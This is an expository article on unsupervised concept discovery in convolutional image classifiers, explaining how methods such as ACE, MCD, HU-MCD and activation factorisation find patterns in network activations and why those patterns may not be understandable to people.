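# Unsupervised concept discovery in convolutional neural networks, and why the patterns found may not be understandable to people

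## Networks, activations and concepts

A convolutional neural network is a computer program that learns to recognise things in images from examples, instead of following rules a programmer wrote. It turns an image into a series of tables of numbers and, in the simplest case, ends with a score for each category it can assign. Training, not a programmer, determines what the intermediate tables represent, so people have to examine the trained network to find out what it picks out in an image.

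In unsupervised concept discovery, an algorithm searches a network's intermediate numbers, or activations, for patterns that recur across many images, without using human labels. A person then examines the images behind each pattern and tries to identify what they share. Often this is easy because the images all show, for example, wheels or striped fur. Sometimes nobody can name the common element, and it is unclear whether the algorithm has failed or the network relies on something that people do not see.

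### From image to feature map

A convolutional layer slides a small window of weights (a filter) across its input. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the numbers under the window and adds up the products. The result, usually after a step that replaces negative values with zero, is an activation, the number that one unit of the network outputs for a given input. Each filter produces one grid of activations, called a channel. A layer has many filters, so it outputs a stack of channels, called its feature map.

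*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced a family of networks that includes the 50-layer ResNet-50. ResNet-50, for example, takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Through successive layers, the grid of positions shrinks from 112 a side to 56, 28, 14 and finally 7, while the number of channels rises from 64 to 2,048. The last convolutional layer therefore outputs a 7 by 7 grid with 2,048 channels, or 100,352 activations. The network averages each channel over the 49 positions and passes the 2,048 averages to a final layer, which computes 1,000 scores, one for each category in the ImageNet photographs used for training.

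*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), an article in the online journal Distill, describes a feature map as a cube, with two dimensions for position in the image and a third for the channel. Cutting ResNet-50's last cube by position gives 49 columns of 2,048 numbers each. Each column roughly describes the patch of the image at its position, about 32 pixels square, but it also reflects much of the surrounding area because the windows of earlier layers overlap.

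Many discovery methods divide the cube this way. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does so for another network, ConvNeXt-Tiny, whose last stage has 7 by 7 positions and 768 channels. Each image yields 49 vectors of 768 numbers, and each vector counts as a separate data point. For ResNet-50, a thousand images would give a table with 49,000 rows and 2,048 columns. As Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) point out in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, the network runs the same filters at every position. Each row therefore describes its own patch in the same terms, so rows from the sky and rows from the pavement can go in one table.

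### Points, directions and clusters

Each row of that table is a point in the layer's latent space, which has 2,048 dimensions. Patches that produce similar activations lie close together. Some methods instead treat an image's whole feature map as a single point, which uses more memory and makes it hard to tell where in the image a property appears.

A direction in this space is a list of 2,048 weights, normally scaled to length one. How far a patch lies along a direction is the sum of its activations, each multiplied by the corresponding weight. In a toy layer with three channels and the direction (0.8, 0, 0.6), a patch with activations (4, 0, 3) scores 3.2 + 1.8 = 5, and a patch with activations (0, 6, 0) scores 0 because the second channel has a weight of 0. ResNet-50 already computes such sums in its final layer. Each of the 1,000 categories has its own 2,048 weights, and its score is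 the weighted sum of the averaged activations, plus a constant. So "police van" is a direction at this layer by construction. Most methods in this field depend on the hypothesis that concepts such as wheels or rust are also directions.

A cluster is a group of points that lie nearer to one another than to the rest. Its centre is also a list of 2,048 numbers, so one can read it as a direction too. Clustering puts each patch in only one group, whereas a patch can score on several directions at once, as a patch showing a muddy wheel presumably should. Several directions together span a subspace, which some methods use where one direction is too narrow.

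### Why single channels make poor units

A single channel is also a direction, one that gives all the weight to one activation. Interpreting the network one channel at a time would be the simplest approach, and early work tried it, often by collecting the images that activate a channel most strongly. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) tested how well this approach works. They ran Broden, a collection of more than 60,000 images with annotations for 1,197 concepts, through AlexNet, an older image classifier. For each concept with pixel-level annotations, they looked for the channel whose strongest activations best overlapped the marked pixels. They then trained a weighted combination of all the channels in the layer to match the same pixels.

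On average, combinations of channels did better than single channels, and for some concepts, even simple ones such as colours, they did up to four times as well. Fong and Vedaldi compared the two on images held out from training. On the training images, a combination can hardly do worse than a single channel, since it can put all its weight on that channel. Performance at marking out a concept peaked at about 8 channels for materials and object parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Many channels also helped with several unrelated concepts, and researchers call such units polysemantic.

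Fong and Vedaldi also argue that a layer has far fewer channels than the network needs concepts. This argument is weaker than the experiment, because ResNet-50's last layer has more channels than Broden has concepts. The argument holds there only if the network needs many more concepts than Broden lists, which may well be true. Some channels are also understandable. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* studies GoogLeNet, whose units seem unusually meaningful, and finds channels that respond to floppy ears. Even in this network, several channels respond to them, and they differ in the droop and length of the ear and in what surrounds it.

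### Concepts, discovered patterns and concept vectors

A concept is a visual property that people can recognise across images, such as stripes or a wheel. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022) ties the term more closely to language, defining a concept as a notion that people can describe in natural language and attach as a label to an image or part of one. This includes scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. People can usually name the properties they recognise, but not always. For example, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* describes the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water, which people recognise but have no good word for.

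A discovered pattern is anything an unsupervised method returns, such as a cluster, direction or subspace, whether or not anyone can name it. Much of the literature calls these outputs "concepts" as soon as the algorithm stops. This is a bad habit because it assumes that people can understand the patterns, and whether they can is the most important question.

A concept vector is a direction in latent space that stands for a concept or a discovered pattern. With labelled examples, one can train a linear classifier to separate the activations of images that show the concept from those of images that do not, and use the direction perpendicular to the boundary as the vector (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022, *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*). Without labels, the vector is a cluster centre or one of the directions that a factorisation produces. The arithmetic is the same however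 the vector was found, which is part of the problem, because any list of 2,048 numbers, even a random one, can be used to rank images from low to high. Yeh and colleagues leave open why only some directions make sense to people.

### Two places to start

In a supervised concept method, people define a concept with labelled examples and then test whether the network's activations represent it. This suits verification, where the requirement is stated in words. In Schwalbe's example, an engineer who wants to check that a pedestrian detector follows the rule that eyes usually belong to a movable object has to find the network's representation of eyes specifically.

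Unsupervised concept discovery looks for patterns that recur in a network's activations. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) give the best-known argument for this approach in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, along with ACE, an algorithm that clusters pieces of images. They object that methods based on labelled concepts only answer the user's queries. The list of possible concepts is endless, and people "might fail to choose the right concepts to query". For instance, they found that the most important pattern for the category "basketball" in one ImageNet classifier was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Someone listing concepts to test would surely include the ball, but might never think of the jerseys.

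Another motive for unsupervised discovery is to avoid the work of finding and labelling examples. *S²COPE* (2026), which uses a vision-language model to propose concepts from unlabelled images, also describes a case where labelling is impossible at first because people have not yet settled on the categories, let alone the concepts, when they collect the data.

Supervised and unsupervised concept methods have different motives but similar mathematics. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, write discovery as an approximation A ≈ ZD, where A is the table of activations, each row of D is a direction, and Z records how much of each direction every data point contains. Clustering, factorisation and sparse autoencoders differ in the constraints they put on Z and D. A supervised method also learns a set of directions, but labels determine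 which ones. Without labels, the choice is much less constrained. For any invertible matrix R, the product of ZR and R⁻¹D equals ZD, so a different set of directions can reproduce the activations equally well. Constraints on Z and D rule out many of these alternatives, but in general not all. Rocchi and colleagues conclude that a low reconstruction error does not show which set of directions is the meaningful one.

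In the first version of *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, from November 2023, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade observe that discovery finds the "most discernible patterns" in the activations, that people may not be able to understand these patterns, and that this limits targeted analysis. For example, an engineer with a question about eyes cannot tell a discovery method to look for them. The method may return a pattern for eyes, one for whole faces, one that mixes eyes with headlights, or nothing related to eyes. In *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024) similarly say that discovery is designed to cover what the network has learned, but that the patterns may mean nothing to people and someone still has to label them by hand. This manual labelling reduces the labour that unsupervised discovery saves.

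### What "most discernible" measures

For these algorithms, a discernible pattern is one that stands out in a table of numbers, which may not be one that a person can make out. What counts as standing out depends on the method and is calculated without human judgement. K-means, a common clustering algorithm, reduces the squared distances between points and their cluster centres as far as it can, so it favours compact groups that are easy to separate. Principal component analysis picks the direction along which the activations vary most. Frequency also matters. Ghorbani and colleagues discard clusters whose members come from only one or a few images, and Zhang and colleagues expect factorisation to find directions that appear often.

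A made-up example shows how much the two senses can differ. In a set of road scenes, grass fills half of all patches and adds 1 to the activations along its direction, while a warning sign fills one patch in a hundred and adds 2 along another direction. A property contributes a variance of p(1 − p)s², where p is the share of patches that show it and s is its strength, so grass contributes 0.25 and the sign about 0.04. A method that ranks by variance would rank grass far above the sign, though a driver would notice the sign first. A faint regularity in image compression or lighting might also vary a great deal in the activations but go unnoticed by a human viewer.

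Ghorbani and colleagues rely on an earlier finding that distances in the later layers of networks trained on ImageNet agree well with how similar images look to people. This helps explain why concept discovery so often returns recognizable things such as wheels and fur, but it is a tendency and does not guarantee that any particular cluster will make sense to people. A few of their clusters were less coherent, which they say could be due to limitations of the method or to things being similar to the network but not to humans. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* had raised the second possibility a year earlier, suggesting that a network might learn abstractions so alien that language could not describe them.

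### What a pattern has to satisfy

Ghorbani and colleagues doubt that anyone can define "concept" precisely, and set out three requirements for a concept-based explanation in place of a definition.

- **Meaningfulness:** each example of the concept means something on its own, as a patch of striped fur does and a single pixel does not, and different people attach similar meanings to it.
- **Coherency:** the examples look like one another and unlike the examples of other concepts.
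- **Importance:** the correct prediction of a category needs the concept to be present.

They present the list as an incomplete starting point. Meaningfulness and coherency depend on how people perceive a concept, so only people can judge them. The algorithm measures importance by how the network's score for the category responds when the activations move in the direction of the concept. A pattern may therefore be important to a network's predictions but mean nothing to anyone. Coherency requires perceptual similarity, but ACE measures distance between activations, on the assumption that the two agree.

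All this suggests an order of work for a researcher examining a trained network. The researcher would first choose a layer, collect its activation vectors and run a discovery method on them. The method could cluster pieces of images, factorise the table of activations or train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. The next step is to show people each pattern's prototype images, which are the images or regions that activate it most strongly, and test whether different people recognise the pattern, can tell it from the others and describe it alike. If people can't make sense of a pattern, the method is the first thing to check, because a fault there would undermine any conclusion about the network. If the pattern survives that check, the researcher can test whether the network's predictions depend on it. If the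 question was about a named concept from the start, or discovery doesn't find that concept, the researcher can collect labelled examples and look for it directly, or use a few labels to guide discovery and check its results.

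## Finding concepts by clustering image pieces

In *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs* (2015), four years before ACE, Wang, Zhang and colleagues used clustering to find concepts in photographs of six kinds of vehicle. They passed cropped photographs through VGG-16, an older image classifier, and took the activation vector at each position of a layer's feature map. They then grouped the vectors with k-means, separately for each kind of vehicle, and called the groups "visual concepts".

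By a rough count, Wang and colleagues found that about 70% of the clusters contained patches that looked alike, compared with about 30% of single channels. They also used the clusters to detect marked points on cars, such as wheels and headlights. The best clusters had a mean average precision of 0.45, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.38 for the best single channels and 0.58 for a classifier trained on labelled patches. Some of the other clusters picked out sky or railway track, and a few had no obvious meaning. Wang and colleagues guessed that these resulted from limits of the clustering and of the network's features.

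### ACE step by step

ACE cuts the images up first and then passes each piece through the network by itself. Ghorbani and colleagues ran it on Inception-V3, an ImageNet classifier, one category at a time:

1. Take 50 random training images of the category.
2. Cut up each image with SLIC, an algorithm that groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour into patches called superpixels. Do this three times, aiming for 15, 50 and 80 pieces, so that some segments hold whole objects and others only a texture. Each image gives 15 + 50 + 80 = 145 segments, and 50 images give 7,250.
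3. Resize each segment to the network's input size, ignoring its proportions, and fill the space around it with grey.
4. Pass every segment through the network and record the activations at "mixed_8", one of the later layers.
5. Sort the segments into 25 clusters with k-means. The average cluster has 290 members.
6. Keep the 40 segments nearest each cluster's centre, which leaves at most 25 × 40 = 1,000.
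7. Drop clusters that are too rare or too small.
8. Score the importance of each remaining cluster with TCAV, the share of the category's images whose score rises when their activations move in the cluster's direction.

Step 7 doesn't make clear whether its rules apply to clusters before or after the trimming in step 6. A cluster is kept if its segments come from more than half of the images, if they come from more than a quarter of the images and number more than 50, or if they number more than 100. After step 6 no cluster has more than 40 segments, so a trimmed cluster can only pass the first rule, which requires segments from at least 26 of the 50 images. If the rules apply before trimming, the average cluster passes easily and very few are removed. Anyone who implements the method has to pick one reading, and the choice affects which patterns people see.

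The example command in *ACE*, the code repository for the method (Ghorbani, Wexler and colleagues, 2019), runs GoogLeNet at the layer "mixed4c". The paper used a different network and a later layer, so running the command does not repeat its experiments.

### What ACE throws away

ACE discards at least 6,250 of the 7,250 segments, or about 86%, before anyone sees a result. The share of information lost is somewhat smaller. ACE divides each image into segments three times, so a discarded piece of tyre may also be part of a larger segment that it keeps, and many discarded segments probably look much like the ones it keeps.

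Ghorbani and colleagues remove outliers by keeping only the 40 segments closest to each cluster's centre. They reason that a segment far from the centre is either meaningless or shows something too uncommon to form a cluster, such as grass in a single photograph of a police van. But they set a fixed number of segments rather than a maximum distance, so a cluster of 290 nearly identical wheels would lose 250 good examples.

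The trimming also makes the clusters look more uniform than they are. The 40 most typical members of a group of 290 will tend to look more alike than the whole group, whatever the network has learned. ACE is meant to explain how a network recognises an entire category, but the remaining pieces support a narrower claim, that the network responds similarly to them at one layer and that its score for the category is sensitive to the direction they share. ACE does not measure how much of the network's evidence was in the discarded 86%.

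### Removing patterns and stitching them together

Two experiments by Ghorbani and colleagues partly address this worry. In the first, they cut 1,000 new images from 100 categories into segments and assigned every segment to the pattern whose examples it most resembled in activation space. They then removed the patterns from the images in order of importance, or started without them and added them back. Adding back the five most important patterns recovered about 80% of the original accuracy, and removing those five made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had classified correctly. Because every segment was assigned to a pattern, this test included untypical segments of the kind that ACE discards.

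The test is weak because it counts patterns but ignores how much of the image they cover. Five patterns could cover almost all of a police van, and no classifier could recognise the van once they were removed. Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, ran a similar test on ten ImageNet categories and plotted accuracy against the fraction of pixels removed. They point out that even with this measure, a method could get the sharpest drop by putting the whole object into one pattern, which would explain nothing.

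In the second experiment, Ghorbani and colleagues pasted examples of a category's four most important patterns at random places on a blank image, and made 100 such images per category. The network classified more than 80% of these images correctly for 20 of the categories, and over 40% for more than half of the categories. Random guessing would be correct one time in a thousand, or 0.1% (the paper prints 0.001%). So loose pieces of zebra skin are enough for Inception-V3 to classify an image as "zebra". These results are good evidence that the patterns influence the network's classifications, but weaker evidence that nothing else does, because in many categories most of the images were misclassified. In those categories, the network may need the parts to be arranged correctly, or may need something that ACE discarded.

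### Multi-dimensional Concept Discovery

Vielhaben and colleagues object to how ACE prepares its segments. SLIC divides an image by colour without using the network, so a segment may not match anything in the activations. Resizing removes scale, so a distant car and a near one end up the same size. The padded pieces also look unlike any training photograph. Their method, MCD, runs whole images through the network without segmenting them and treats the vector at each position of the last feature map as a data point, as Wang and colleagues did.

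MCD replaces k-means with sparse subspace clustering. For each activation vector, the algorithm looks for a way to write it as a weighted sum of other vectors, using as few of them as possible:

φᵢ = Σⱼ rᵢⱼ φⱼ, with rᵢᵢ = 0 so that no vector can use itself.

A vector can be reconstructed by combining a few others from the same low-dimensional subspace, so vectors in the same subspace tend to be used in each other's reconstructions. The algorithm then treats |rᵢⱼ| + |rⱼᵢ| as the strength of the link between vectors i and j, and divides the vectors into groups with strong links within each group and weak links between groups.

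A toy layer with three channels shows how sparse subspace clustering differs from k-means. Suppose a faint wheel gives (1, 0, 0), a vivid wheel (5, 0, 0) and a faint window (0, 1, 0). The faint wheel is 4 away from the vivid wheel but only 1.4 from the window, so clustering by distance would group the two faint patches. Sparse subspace clustering groups the wheels, because one vector is five times the other. Wang and colleagues had handled the same problem by scaling every vector to length one before k-means, a step they found crucial. Scaling is enough when each pattern is a single direction, but it helps less when a pattern spreads over several directions.

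MCD next runs principal component analysis inside each cluster and keeps the main directions of variation, using a rule of thumb to estimate how many to keep. The subspace they span is the discovered pattern. For a ResNet-50 and ten ImageNet categories, the patterns had 44 directions on average. MCD then collects every direction perpendicular to all the patterns into one leftover subspace. To show a pattern to people, it picks the images containing the positions with the largest components in that pattern's subspace.

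### Why the contributions add up

With the leftover included, the subspaces span the whole latent space, so any activation vector φ can be split into one part for each subspace. The split is unique only if the patterns' subspaces are independent, meaning that none overlaps with the combined span of the others. Vielhaben and colleagues assume only that no two overlap, which does not guarantee independence when there are three or more. This hardly matters in practice, because a few hundred directions in a 2,048-dimensional space will almost always be independent.

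ResNet-50's score for a category is w·φ + b, where φ is now the image's averaged activation vector, w the category's weights and b the constant. Since φ is the sum of its parts, w·φ is the sum of w times each part:

score = w·φ₁ + w·φ₂ + … + w·φ(leftover) + b

Each term is one pattern's contribution, and together with the constant they equal the category score exactly.

For example, let pattern A be the direction (1, 0, 0), pattern B the direction (1, 1, 0) and the leftover (0, 0, 1). An image with average activations (4, 3, 2) splits into (1, 0, 0) for A, (3, 3, 0) for B and (0, 0, 2) for the leftover. If the category's weights are (2, −1, 0.5), the contributions are 2, 3 and 1. Their sum is 6, which matches the direct calculation, 8 − 3 + 1.

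This completeness relation holds for any independent subspaces, including random ones, because the leftover absorbs whatever the patterns miss. It therefore doesn't guarantee that the patterns reflect the model's actual reasoning, though Vielhaben and colleagues treat it as if it does. Each pattern's contribution also depends on which other patterns are in the set. If B in the example is replaced with (0, 1, 0), A's contribution rises from 2 to 8 and B's becomes −3, even though the total is still 6 and neither A nor the network has changed.

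A more informative number is how little ends up in the leftover. MCD's completeness score is

η = 1 − |w(leftover)|² / |w|²,

where w(leftover) is the part of the category's weights that lies in the leftover subspace. In the toy example, η = 1 − 0.25/5.25, or about 0.95. On the ten ImageNet categories, MCD needed 4.8 patterns on average to reach 0.5. That is roughly 212 of the 2,048 directions, and a random subspace of that size would score only about 0.1, so the patterns do capture directions that the classifier uses. Half of the weight vector's squared length is still outside them.

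Vielhaben and colleagues illustrate the method with an image of a police van. They interpret the five patterns found in it as windows with livery, livery, blue lights, building and tyres. All five raised the score for that image, the first two by far the most. The leftover, which was mainly background, lowered it.

### HU-MCD

Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, return to using segments, with better segmentation and a better way of feeding the segments to the network. Their method, HU-MCD, cuts 400 images per category into segments with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a large segmentation network. It uses SAM's finest division of each image and ignores masks that cover less than 1% of the image. It then follows MCD, with sparse subspace clustering, a basis for each cluster and a leftover subspace, but its data points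 are whole segments instead of grid positions.

Grey padding can itself affect a network's output, so HU-MCD avoids it by adapting layer masking from *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2022). The algorithm carries the mask through the network along with the activations. Before each convolution, it fills a strip just outside the segment with averages of the neighbouring values, so that the filters do not respond to an artificial edge. After the convolution, it keeps only the positions whose windows touched the segment, and the final average includes only those positions. When Balasubramanian and Feizi used layer masking to hide half of each image in random 16-pixel squares, a ResNet-50 still classified more than 70% of images correctly.

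Grobrügge and colleagues had to adjust this because SAM's outlines are exact. If the area around a neatly cut tyre is filled with tyre colours, its round shape disappears. They therefore start masking only after the first layer, which lets in a narrow band of the real surroundings. When the segment is a large background, this band would show the outline of the missing object, so they shrink any mask that covers more than a quarter of the image. They describe this as pragmatic but not flawless.

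HU-MCD sets the number of clusters to the average number of segments per image. This is less arbitrary than ACE's 25 clusters, but it assumes that an image contains about one segment of each pattern. A bus with ten windows yields ten segments of one pattern. A category photographed in many settings can have far more patterns than any single image has segments.

The completeness relation holds for any input vector, so when a segment passes through the network alone, the contributions add up to the network's score for that segment. This score need not equal the segment's share of the score for the full image.

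In tests that removed or restored patterns, HU-MCD's importance scores generally predicted the network's accuracy better than those of ACE or MCD. ACE did little better than chance when patterns were added to a hidden image. People also found HU-MCD's patterns easier to recognise. The removal tests may slightly favour HU-MCD because they remove whole image regions, and the regions HU-MCD gets from SAM follow object edges, while MCD's come from a coarse grid.

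### Human judgement in the segmenter

Nobody labels concepts in HU-MCD, but people helped decide what counts as a piece of an image. *Segment Anything* (Mintun, Ravi and colleagues, 2023) describes how professional annotators outlined objects to train SAM. The researchers suggested that they outline things "they could name or describe", in order of prominence, but did not collect the names. The annotators produced most of the first 10.2 million masks with the model's help, and the model then generated 1.1 billion more on its own. What SAM treats as a segment is therefore based on what people can name and tend to notice.

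Grobrügge and colleagues say this is why people can tell HU-MCD's patterns apart. That is a real advantage, but the method can also miss patterns that the network uses. If a network relies on a gradient of light that runs across a car and the road beneath it, for example, SAM would separate the car from the road before clustering begins, and the gradient could never form a segment. Vielhaben and colleagues argue that pushing explanations towards familiar concepts can make a model look more interpretable than it is, and they expect that networks rely partly on features that are not human-like. For anyone who wants to know whether a network uses something unfamiliar, it is worth running MCD as well.

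The choice of segmenter affects how much human judgement enters the method. *Segment Anything without Supervision* (2024) presents a segmenter that aims to do without human masks. By contrast, *SAM 3* (2025) uses training data that pair masks with noun phrases, and annotators reject masks that do not fit the phrase and phrases that are too ambiguous to mark in the image. Prompting SAM 3 with a list of phrases would attach names to the image pieces at the first step, so the method would no longer be unsupervised in any useful sense.

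### Choosing the settings

SLIC is fast, needs no training and works at any resolution, which is why Ghorbani and colleagues chose it over neural segmenters. Its failures are easy to spot if someone looks at the segments before clustering them. When many pieces contain half a wheel and half a kerb, no later step will recover a clean wheel. Tidying up the pieces may not help much. *SegDiscover* (Huang, Chen and Rudin, 2022) merged small and ragged superpixels with their neighbours, and the merging alone left the overlap with human-labelled regions almost unchanged (10.1% before, 10.0% after) and reduced pixel accuracy from 48% to 46%. SAM gives much cleaner pieces but introduces the filter described above, and a poor result is harder to notice because the pieces look neat. It helps to repeat the run with a different segmenter, or with none, because a pattern that then disappears probably depends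 partly on the segmenter.

The choice of layer affects the scale of the concepts that clustering can find. Ghorbani and colleagues compared several layers and chose "mixed_8" as a compromise, since earlier layers group colours and textures better and later ones group objects better. In the car experiments of Wang and colleagues, an earlier layer detected wheels better than a later one (0.92 against 0.83) but windscreens worse (0.51 against 0.61). If the layer is too early, clusters mix unrelated things of one colour, and if it is too late, they contain whole objects with their backgrounds, and the regions are as blocky as the 7 by 7 grid. MCD and HU-MCD leave little choice of layer, because their contributions add up exactly only when every step after the layer is linear. A user who wants textures from an early layer has to give up the exact sum or approximate it.

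There is no correct number of clusters, and the right order of magnitude depends on the method and the network. When Vielhaben and colleagues used k-means in MCD, it reached a completeness of 0.5 with only 2.7 patterns on average, but these were so broad that they were hard to tell apart. Single perpendicular directions needed 147 patterns to reach the same completeness. The number also depends on how the network was trained. For the category "beach wagon", five patterns reached a completeness of 0.89 for one ResNet-50 and 0.49 for another trained with a newer recipe. Too few clusters leave two or three kinds of thing visibly mixed in one group, while too many produce near-duplicates. For example, ACE returned wavy, calm and shiny sea as three patterns, and Ghorbani and colleagues could not tell whether the network really distinguishes them.

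Starting with too many clusters is safer than starting with too few, because duplicate clusters are easier to merge than mixed ones are to separate. Wang and colleagues began with hundreds and merged them, and for cars, 176 merged clusters detected parts as well as 256 unmerged ones. Huang and colleagues first use k-means to make a surplus of small clusters and then group their centres, because k-means works poorly when clusters differ greatly in size. For 27 final groups, starting from 100 clusters gave a 14.8% overlap with human-labelled regions, compared with 11.2% when starting from 27. This overlap measures how well the groups match people's categories, not how faithfully they represent the network.

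Some filtering is unavoidable, because every clustering algorithm has to put stray segments somewhere. Vielhaben and colleagues criticise ACE for filtering, but their own method, MCD, also does it. MCD discards vectors that are hard to rebuild from the others, with a cutoff at the 75th percentile, which would remove a quarter of them. However, its η gives some idea of what the remaining patterns fail to cover, and ACE has no comparable measure.

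Filtering by frequency is riskier. For example, a network may learn to rely on a photographer's watermark that appears in one in ten pictures of a category. About five of 50 images would contain it, so ACE would most likely drop the cluster as too rare, even though an engineer would want to know about it. Bad filtering is rarely visible in the final pictures, because filtering makes them look good. The best check is to look at what it removed. Wang and colleagues displayed random members from the 500 best matches for a cluster next to the six closest ones, and anyone running ACE can do the same with the segments beyond the nearest 40. If those segments no longer resemble the displayed examples, the pattern is less consistent than it looked.

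## Finding concepts by factorising activations

Factorisation describes each patch as a mixture of patterns, with a score for each pattern, whereas clustering puts each patch in one group. Researchers can also use the scores to rebuild the patch's activations and feed these back into the network, which directly measures what the patterns leave out.

### One formula with different constraints

Suppose an engineer has 100 images of one category and wants 10 patterns from the last feature map of ResNet-50. With 49 positions per image, the activation table V has 4,900 rows and 2,048 columns, or about 10 million numbers. Zhang and colleagues, who named their method ICE, write the table as

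V = SP + U.

S has 4,900 rows and 10 columns, and P has 10 rows and 2,048 columns. Each row of P is a direction, and each row of S contains one patch's scores on the 10 directions. U is the difference between V and the product SP. Together, S and P contain 69,480 numbers, less than 1% as many as V.

K-means, principal component analysis (PCA) and non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) all look for the S and P that leave the smallest squared error, and differ in which S and P they allow:

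- **K-means** minimises ‖V − SP‖², where each row of S has a single 1 and nine 0s.
- **PCA** minimises ‖(V − μ) − SP‖², where μ is the average row of V and the rows of P are perpendicular and have length one.
- **NMF** minimises ‖V − SP‖², where no entry of S or P is negative.

K-means is also a factorisation of this kind. Each row of S has a single 1, so multiplying it by P picks out one row of P, and SP replaces every patch with the centre of its cluster. *k-Means Clustering Is Matrix Factorization* (Bauckhage, 2015) shows that the usual k-means objective equals this squared error, and that for a given S the best rows of P are the cluster averages. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) puts all three methods and sparse autoencoders into one formula.

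PCA always has the lowest squared error for a given number of directions. Requiring the directions to be perpendicular doesn't raise the error, because one can replace any set of directions with perpendicular ones that span the same subspace. The constraints in k-means and NMF do raise it. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes NMF as a looser version of k-means, since a patch may have several non-zero scores, though none can be negative.

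### Mouths and eyes

Zhang and colleagues explain the difference between the methods with a plot of "mouth" against "eyes". As a numerical example, suppose two channels have activations of (4, 0) for a patch that shows a mouth, (0, 4) for one that shows eyes and (2, 2) for one that shows both.

The average of the three patches is (2, 2). The patches differ from it by (2, −2), (−2, 2) and (0, 0), which all lie along the direction (1, −1). PCA can therefore rebuild every patch exactly from the average and one score per patch. Without the usual scaling of the direction to length one, the scores are 2, −2 and 0. The direction represents "mouth rather than eyes".

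NMF can't use a direction with a −1 in it. Its best single direction is (1, 1), which rebuilds all three patches as (2, 2) and so loses the difference between them. With two directions, it finds (1, 0) for the mouth and (0, 1) for the eyes, and rebuilds the patches exactly. K-means needs three centres to do the same, one for each patch, because it can't represent the third patch as a mixture of the other two. With only two centres, it has to group the third patch with one of the others. If it groups it with the eyes patch, the centre of that cluster is (1, 3).

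The description with the fewest scores is thus the hardest to name. "Mouth rather than eyes" is not something people look for in a photograph, and the score on it is ambiguous. A patch of blank wall, (0, 0), would score 0 on this direction, the same as the patch with both a mouth and eyes, and PCA would rebuild the wall as (2, 2). People are usually shown only the highest-scoring images, which makes this worse. They will see mouths, call the pattern "mouth" and never learn that a low score means eyes. When using PCA, it therefore helps to look at the images at both ends.

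This example is easy for NMF because each channel already represents one concept and each concept appears alone in at least one patch. If every patch contained both concepts, other pairs of non-negative directions would fit the data just as well.

Fel, Boutin and colleagues compared the methods on the last layer of ResNet-50 for ten ImageNet categories. To measure stability, they reran each method on different subsets of the images, paired the resulting directions and recorded how much each pair differed.

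| Method | Relative reconstruction error | Share of scores equal to zero | Difference between subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| K-means | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

NMF is only slightly less accurate than PCA and far more stable, though k-means is more stable still. PCA can also reconstruct a patch using negative activations, which a layer that replaces negative values with zero never outputs. Because PCA finds patterns that vary between images, it may also miss features that stay the same. If every photograph in a dog category shows the dog's head, heads contribute little variance, so PCA includes them in the average instead of identifying them as a separate pattern.

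### ICE and the way back to a prediction

ICE fits P on training images of one category and then keeps it fixed. For a new image, it finds the scores S that best rebuild the image's activations from P, multiplies S by P and passes the result through the rest of the network in place of the original activations. The difference between the network's original output for image I, F(I), and its output from the rebuilt activations, F̂(I), shows how much the patterns leave out. ACE can't rebuild the activations from its concepts, because it discards most of its segments.

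Zhang and colleagues define two measures of fidelity:

Fid_c = the share of images for which F̂ and F predict the same category

Fid_r = Σ|F(I) − F̂(I)| / Σ|F(I)|

The second uses the score for the correct category, and lower is better. (They add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.)

To illustrate both measures, the three patches above can serve as three images for a toy network with two categories, "dog" with weights (3, 1) and "owl" with weights (1, 2). The dog scores are 12, 4 and 8 and the owl scores are 4, 8 and 6, so the predictions are dog, owl, dog. Rebuilding the patches from the two k-means centres, (4, 0) and (1, 3), changes the dog scores to 12, 6 and 6. The third patch now has an owl score of 7, so its prediction changes to owl. Fid_c is therefore 2/3, and Fid_r for "dog", taken over all three images for simplicity, is (0 + 2 + 2)/24, or about 0.17.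 NMF with two directions gets the best possible values, a Fid_c of 1 and a Fid_r of 0.

Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on two ResNet-50 networks, one for ImageNet's 1,000 categories and one for 200 bird species, using 5 to 50 patterns per category. PCA was the most faithful on both measures and k-means the least. NMF stayed close to PCA, but the gap widened as the number of patterns grew. For Fid_c, they restricted the rebuilt version's predictions to five top categories, which makes agreement easier than it would be among all 1,000.

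They also suggest that, where a wrong explanation would be harmful, one could discard the original final layers and use the rebuilt version to make predictions. Accuracy would fall by 2 to 5% with PCA or NMF and at least 30 patterns, but the explanation would be exact because it would describe the model making the predictions. People would still have to make sense of at least 30 patterns per category, so they might not understand the explanation.

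At the last layer, ICE gets the importance of each pattern almost for free. With W for the category's weights and b for its constant,

score = mean(S)·PW + mean(U)·W + b.

PW is a list of 10 numbers, one for each pattern, and is the same for every image. Multiplying a pattern's average score in an image by the pattern's importance gives its contribution to the image's category score. The term with U corresponds to the leftover subspace in MCD.

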